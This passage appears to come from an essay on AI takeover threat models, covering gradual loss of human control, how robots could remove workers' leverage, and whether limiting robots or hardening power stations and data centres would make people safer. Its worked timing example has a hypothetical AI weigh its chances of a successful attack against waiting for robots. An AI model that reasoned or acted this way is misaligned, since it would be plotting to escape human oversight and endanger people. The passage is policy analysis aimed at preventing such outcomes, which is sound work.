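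Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version of this that does end in a takeover. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI spreads slowly through the economy and people patch each problem as it appears. Eventually AIs acting together could cut people out if they tried, and nobody would notice anything different on the day that became possible.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, describes one in which AI systems come to run society without people ever challenging them. This is hard to believe, because people often challenge new technology. Carlsmith mentions that countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after well-known accidents, and that people have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. But a gradual loss of control might not produce an accident for people to react to. Their weapons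 wouldn't help either, because there would be no enemy to use them against.

Robots matter in this case because they could make the loss permanent. People who do essential physical work can refuse to do it. In May 1974, power-station workers in Northern Ireland cut the electricity supply during a strike that brought down the regional government within two weeks. If robots ran the power stations, people would lose that leverage over an AI or anyone who controlled it.

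### Would limiting the number of robots make people safer?

If an AI needs robots before it can do without people, governments could limit the number of robots. Carlsmith thinks a frightening enough failure might lead countries to agree on large-scale bans on certain automated systems.

A limit on robots would help most against an AI that wanted to kill everyone and survive. Lee thought sustaining a society run by an AI would take tens of millions of people. If a robot can work 140 hours a week, it replaces three and a half people who work 40. A million robots would then replace 3.5 million people, less than a fifth of the workers needed if the true number is 20 million. An AI might still survive on a much smaller scale by running fewer copies and relying on scrap, as in Byrnes's scenario.

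A limit on robots would do less to prevent damage, which may take few robots or none. It would also do little to stop an AI from seizing control and keeping people at work. It would give an AI that wanted to survive more reason to choose that plan.

Limiting robots could even make an AI attack sooner. In the timing example, the AI has a 30% chance of success if it acts immediately. If it expects robots in three years, waiting for them raises that chance to 41%, so it waits. If a limit delays the robots until ten years from now, waiting gives it only a 9% chance, so it acts immediately. The limit makes people safer overall, but they lose three years in which they might have found a way to make the AI safe.

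Suppose people also improve security at data centres, laboratories and power stations, so that an immediate attack has only a 5% chance of succeeding. The AI's best option is then to wait ten years for a 9% chance. Without the limit, better security wouldn't change the AI's best option, because it could still wait three years for a 41% chance. So the two measures are much more effective together than separately.

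Limiting robots would mean giving up large benefits, because robots could do dangerous jobs, help care for old people and make most goods cheaper. Countries that accepted a limit might also fall behind those that didn't. Carlsmith makes the same point about AI developers, who may lose out to less careful competitors unless they all coordinate. A limit would also have little effect without China, which makes most of the world's humanoids and would have the most to lose by agreeing. Ukraine, which uses robots to supply its soldiers, would be very unlikely to give them up.

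A limit on robots would be easier to enforce than one on software, because robots come from factories that inspectors can visit. Inspectors could also track the scarce gearboxes that humanoids need. The hard part would be defining a robot. Manufacturers could get around a rule that covered only humanoids by putting the same arms on wheels, but a rule that covered every machine an AI could control would include cars, drones and factory arms.

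Governments could get some of the benefit more cheaply by restricting what robots do. They could require people to keep running power stations, chip plants and robot factories, and require that those workers practise regularly and have manual controls that software can't override. Companies would then have to pay workers they might not otherwise need, and would be tempted to turn those jobs into a formality. That happens in AI 2027, where leaders and managers keep their positions but only pretend to do their jobs.
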